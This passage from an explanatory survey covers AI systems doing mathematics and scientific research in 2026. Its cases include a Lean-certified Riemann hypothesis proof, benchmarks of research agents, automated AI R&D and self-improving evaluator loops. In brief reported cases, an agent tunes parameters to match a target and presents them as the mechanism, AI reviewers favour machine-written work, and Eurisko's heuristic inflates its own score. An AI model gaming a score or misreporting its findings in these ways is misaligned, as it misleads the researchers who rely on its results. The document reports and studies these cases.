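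*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's site, describes how Claude completed a calculation about a month after Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, posed it as a public challenge. He chose it because researchers knew how to do it in principle, but its size seemed to put it out of reach. Because the method was already known, the result is less impressive as an insight.

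The largest claim came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some that are easy to find. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no paper, only a four-page note and Lean code.

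Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof a day later. They ran several independently written checkers on the 17 million lines, and two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false result. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). This is the best-checked of the autumn's claims because the certified statement is Mathlib's own.

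Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. He chose the approach, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone, though he says Claude outpaced him towards the end. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether he could receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the prize's rules predate AI.

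Human checking is already falling behind. By 24 November Anthropic had published another Claude proof, of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant about how hard it is to calculate certain sums of products. The proof passed Lean and a second checker, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports, quoting Anthropic's documentation, that no human mathematician had checked it.

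### Who did which part

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who judged the answer | Earlier human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Google DeepMind | A program that counts multiplications | Strassen's method |
| Unit distance problem | Erdős posed it, OpenAI set it | OpenAI, then outside mathematicians | Algebraic number theory |
| Epoch AI's Erdős problems | Bloom | Lean | 476,000 papers supplied to the model |
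| ETH | OpenAI | Lean, with an outside examination under way in October | Decades of faster 3-SAT algorithms |
| Kakeya conjecture | OpenAI | Lean, then any mathematician who reads it | Proof for three dimensions |
| Yang–Mills existence | OpenAI | Lean and five physicists | Balaban's programme |
| Fermat in Lean | Anthropic | Lean and Buzzard | The complete proof |
| Hawking–Page transition | A physicist | Cross-checks by Claude and the physicist | Two decades of partial calculations |
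| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Lean, its developers and Rubinstein | More than 160 years of research on the zeta function |

Human mathematicians or physicists had posed every one of these problems, usually long before. So although the evidence for the mechanism premise is very strong for finding proofs, a step many people attribute to insight, it is almost absent for choosing problems. A list of famous open problems already reflects a great deal of judgement, because people kept the questions whose answers they expected to matter. AM chose its own topics in the 1970s but soon ran out of interesting ones. A comparable test today would be to let a model write its own list of conjectures, then see whether mathematicians took any of them up.

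## Research without an automatic checker

Most research has no equivalent of the Lean kernel. A biologist who finds that a drug slows tumours in mice still has to convince colleagues that the effect is real, that it matters, and that it suggests a sensible next experiment. In the mathematical cases, people did much of this work by choosing the problems beforehand and deciding afterwards which results deserved attention. To test whether software can do this work, researchers have to rely on a human reader, another language model or a slow experiment to evaluate its output, and all of these can be wrong.

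### Predictions and explanations

In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents find explanations as well as answers. They worked with ten scientists to choose 26 problems in neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics, computer science, geophysics and chemistry that other researchers had only partly solved. Each problem begins with a puzzling observation. For example, two computer models of the plasma in ARC, a planned fusion reactor, agree on how well the plasma holds its energy, but their predictions of its power output differ by a factor of two.

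The agent has to find out why. It can experiment on a simulator for up to four hours and search the web for anything except the research behind the problem. It then hands in a written explanation, a program that uses the explanation to make predictions, and a log of its experiments. The researchers score this work in three ways.

- Two language models check whether the explanation contradicts basic assumptions of the field.
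- The program has to predict measurements that the agent hasn't seen.
- The same two models answer yes-or-no questions, 306 in all, about whether the explanation accounts for things that experts care about. In a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, one such matter is why ice deforms differently when squeezed and when stretched.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions answered | Problems where the explanation broke a basic assumption |
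|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The best agents predict almost as well as the scientists' own explanations do, but the agents' explanations account for much less. Vafa and colleagues found the same gap with planetary orbits, and here it appears in problems that working scientists chose. In one neuroscience problem, an agent adjusted the strengths of connections between nerve cells until the output matched the target, then presented those strengths as the mechanism. In the ARC problem, Claude Fable 5.1 identified a quirk of the simulator as a possible cause of a result but didn't run the test that would have settled the question.

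The comparison favours the scientists in some ways. Geng and colleagues based many of the insight questions on human scientists' findings, so a different but equally good explanation would lose points. The scientists also had far more time than the agents' four hours. On the other hand, the judging models were probably too generous. A fusion expert thought Claude Fable 5.1's work on ARC was the best submission they had reviewed, but closer to a master's student's than a researcher's. The judges could also run the simulator to work out what followed from an explanation. When they had to rely on what the agent had submitted, Claude Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%, so nearly half of its original score had depended on the judges' own work.

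When the researchers told Claude Fable 5.1 that a good explanation should open up new research, the insight part of its score rose by 10 points on one problem and 8 on another. When they showed it the insight questions in advance, the gains on the same two problems were 32.5 and 16 points. Two problems are a small sample, but the gains suggest that the agent could have found more if it had known which questions were worth asking, which a scientist facing a new observation isn't told.

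### Whether people have to understand the result

Geng and colleagues treat an explanation as something a program can submit. Some mathematicians think this overlooks the purpose of their subject. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration on mathematics and AI. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that they see a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians, and object to the "mass production" of proofs.

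The 25 prize winners call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Teachers set problems to develop students' skills, and a program that supplies the answer doesn't develop those skills. Vedomosti's *Ведущие математики мира заявили об опасности ИИ для науки* (2026) also reports the claim that ideas conceived by AI will never fully come to life unless trained mathematicians develop them and fit them into the rest of mathematics. Tao (2026), who had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, was among the 25 and invited others to sign. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

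In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says what counts as understanding keeps changing. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. In the other reply, Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, says universities and journals have rewarded output for decades, and he thinks it strange to blame machines for being good at producing it.

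Tukanoan cooks keep their families safe with a manioc recipe whose steps they can't explain, and an engineer can likewise use a theorem that only Lean has checked. So a result that nobody understands can still be knowledge that people use and pass on. But mathematicians often find the next theorem through the method of a proof more than through the statement it proves. The declaration therefore gives reason to doubt that counting solved problems measures progress. It is not an argument that software could never understand mathematics, and the 25 signatories don't need one, because their concern is what happens to people.

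An earlier declaration concerns the choice of problems. Sixteen researchers drafted it after a 2025 conference in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. According to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* (2026), they fear that mathematicians will give priority to questions that suit AI. This could happen even if people choose every problem. If a Lean proof of a short combinatorial statement costs a few hundred dollars, and nobody can price an answer to a vague question about what a good definition would be, money and attention will tend to go to the proof.

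### Two unpublished research questions

With an open conjecture, it is at least clear what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions for which this is unclear. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the people who had written the papers to grade the agents' work. Because the answers were unpublished, the agents could neither remember them nor look them up.

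One question was about the personas a language model can take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data have drifted beyond what a model for tables of data can handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a $3,000 budget for the language model, and further computing credits to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The researchers fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, gave them an extra day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

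The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other, said the agent had tried a few signals, found that none of them worked and concluded that no such signal existed. The agents did produce some minor findings that interested the authors. For example, researchers already knew that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, and an agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

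The agents went wrong early, even though their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. The agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses first, on small or made-up data sets, and dropped them when a test failed. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budgets unspent.

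The agents also received plenty of criticism. Kirgis and colleagues told them to have other AI systems review their drafts, and over about fifteen rounds of revision the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but gave the fatal ones no more weight than minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. So the systems could detect problems, but not judge how serious they were or how to respond.

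The graders had spent months on their own answers and knew that AI had written the papers, which could have made them harsh. Two papers are a tiny sample, and companies have released stronger models since. In a run on one of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures weren't peculiar to Claude or the software around it. The results are good evidence of what the models of mid-2026 could do, but only weak evidence of what any program could do.

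Anonymous peer review, the more usual test, also has weaknesses. The AI company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But when the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company that submits many papers can therefore get one accepted by luck. If each poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

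### Software with a laboratory

In biology and chemistry, evaluating an idea depends partly on physical experiments. Ross King and colleagues reported the best-known early case in 2009, a robot called Adam that studied baker's yeast. Biochemists knew that certain chemical reactions occurred in yeast but not which genes encoded the enzymes responsible. Adam proposed candidate genes, chose experiments, grew yeast strains that lacked each candidate, and measured how different nutrients affected their growth. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the evidence supported 12 that were new.

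King's team had supplied the model of yeast's chemistry, the list of missing genes and the type of experiment. Adam chose among hypotheses within that framework and did the physical work. Adam's record is good evidence that software can carry out the full cycle of hypothesis and experiment, but only for a question that people have already put into a form it can use.

A newer yeast system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has produced 1,933 hypotheses. If each needed a two-day experiment, testing them one at a time would take more than ten years, while running 100 at once would take about 40 days. A language model can write a hypothesis in seconds, so research is limited by laboratory time and by judgement about which hypotheses to test. Weitzman's growth model predicted this bottleneck.

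Chemistry comes closer to having an automatic checker. Instruments can measure how much of the wanted product a reaction gives, and software can use that number as a score, much as AlphaEvolve does. But instruments can't show whether the molecule was worth making. If it is meant to be a drug, for example, finding out could take ten years and a clinical trial.

### AI systems that work on AI

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so the need for laboratories is less of an obstacle. A better AI system may also do better AI research, so one improvement can lead to others.

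Anthropic has tried using automated researchers on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues had a group of agents work in parallel on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Kirgis and colleagues list the experiment among those with an automatic score, since the trained model's performance shows how well a method works. The agents did better than people who had limited time for the same task. But people had turned a broad worry about supervision into a number that a program could raise, and that work was a large part of the research.

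Companies have also begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, by a measure it calls the R&D Automation Index. People still supervise this work. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the figure is more reliable as evidence of a trend than as a measure of the share.

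Even at face value, 26% makes less difference than it seems to. If software does a share *s* of the work in no time at all and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*)

The factor is about 1.35 when *s* is 0.26, 2 when *s* is 0.5, and 10 when *s* is 0.9. Most of the benefit therefore comes as *s* approaches 1, and a few jobs that only people can do, such as choosing the question, can limit the whole process.

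In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the priorities, so by this definition the intern does not choose problems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. These measurements are also OpenAI's own, and they fit Kirgis and colleagues' result quite well, since both show strong engineering under human direction.

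### When the loop keeps itself going

Some forecasters expect automated AI research to feed on itself, with each improvement making the next one easier. The economists' equation for the growth of ideas shows what this would take. Now let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *Z* for the amount of research on it. The percentage growth of *A* is *Z* divided by *A*^(1 − φ), where a lower φ means that improvements get harder to find faster. Suppose that better AI does more of the research, so that *Z* rises in proportion to *A*^σ. Then

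growth of *A* = constant × *A*^(σ − (1 − φ))

The number σ is roughly the percentage by which research increases when AI gets 1% better. If σ is larger than 1 − φ, growth speeds up as AI improves. If the two are equal, growth stays steady. If σ is smaller, growth slows unless companies keep adding researchers and computers.

If 1 − φ is 1.8, as in the earlier example about American research, and σ is 0.5, each doubling of AI quality cuts its growth rate to about 41% of what it was. If σ is 2, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%. Nobody knows whether 1.8 is right for AI software, and small changes in σ or 1 − φ can turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

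Cunningham and colleagues examined this feedback in September 2026 and found that it is not yet strong enough for the loop to sustain itself. This is expected while people still do the slowest steps, because σ stays low as long as research has to wait for people. σ could rise quickly as the last of those steps are automated, for the same reason that most of the benefit of automation comes at the end. Progress in AI doesn't depend on this happening soon, because companies have so far kept increasing their research spending.

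The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the feedback will ever stay strong enough for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that a claim of sustained, accelerating self-improvement needs very strong evidence, and that the growth assumptions behind it are poorly supported. Good ideas get harder to find, as falling research productivity suggests. A single slow step, such as building a chip factory, can delay everything else, and there are physical limits on chips and energy. He adds that ability grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. In chess, computing power has grown exponentially, while playing strength has risen by roughly the same number of rating points each year.

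The last argument depends on how one measures ability. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 200-point gain roughly triples a player's odds against a fixed opponent. Steady growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in odds, and intelligence has no agreed unit. The other objections don't depend on units. Bottlenecks look like the most serious of these, since the agents of 2026 still run into them.

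Thorstad also argues against a much stronger claim than the one about intellectual progress. Software could make knowledge grow as it has among people without ever accelerating. His objections would threaten the cost premise only if the resources software needs for each new result rose faster than people could supply them. In mathematics, the price of solving an open problem has recently been falling.

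### Improving the judge

A program that keeps improving at research needs an evaluator that improves with it. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that AI reviewers rejected every draft that deserved rejection, but both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI reviewers could be used to train research agents.

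*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes an attempt to improve the evaluators and the agents together. The first half of the name refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. The second half refers to the Gödel machine, a program, so far only theoretical, that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Recent versions drop the proof and keep changes that score well on a test, and in the Red Queen version the test can change too.

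1. The system starts with one workspace, a body of code that contains agents for a task, evaluators that judge their work, and an agent that edits the code.
2. At each step, it either makes an edited copy of a promising workspace or tests an existing one on another task. It keeps the copies, so later versions build on earlier ones.
3. For a period called an epoch, one evaluator stays fixed and judges every agent. Meanwhile, new evaluators compete on a separate set of examples for which the right verdict is already known.
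4. When the epoch ends, the best challenger replaces the fixed evaluator if it has the higher score on those examples.
5. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator and judges old work again only when it needs to.

The system ranks candidates by a cautious estimate of their success rate, the value that the true rate exceeds with 95% probability given the results so far. This estimate is about 0.64 for a candidate that has passed 9 of 10 tests and about 0.73 for one that has passed 80 of 100, so the second ranks higher despite its lower raw rate. The system is therefore less likely to copy a candidate that was only lucky.

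An improving reviewer helped even in software engineering, which has automatic tests. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the best coding agent from a search with a changing evaluator passed 82.1% of tasks that the search had never used, compared with 75.0% for the same kind of search without one. The underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 68.8% at the same low level of effort without either search. In the run with the changing evaluator, 83% of the edits the system kept changed code that coders and reviewers shared, so an improvement for one could help the other.

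There is no automatic test for scientific papers. The researchers anchored the system's reviewers to a set of real papers with known accept or reject decisions. Writers that evolved with these reviewers got 40.5% of their papers past a panel of AI judges, up from 21.8%, but no human expert judged the papers. Kirgis and colleagues' experience suggests work that passes an AI panel could still fail a specialist's review. One of the AI tools their agents could use recommended accepting early drafts that the other tools criticised.

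AI reviewers also tend to favour AI-written work. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with papers by people and by machines. But the method assumes that the earlier reviewer was wrong to accept those papers, and a reviewer could also earn the reward by learning to recognise a machine's style.

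The Red Queen system tests its evaluators on outside examples with known verdicts, so an evaluator can't gain promotion by rating its own descendants highly. This prevents the kind of failure seen in Eurisko, where a heuristic inflated its own score. But the examples also determine what the system counts as good work. The reviewers' verdicts reflect decisions by conference committees, and when NeurIPS repeated decisions of this kind, the results often differed. People also revise their standards, and sometimes decide that a paper most reviewers disliked was important. Mendel's paper on inheritance was not widely recognized until 34 years after its publication, and a program that had learned from the verdicts of 1866 would have had no reason to select it.
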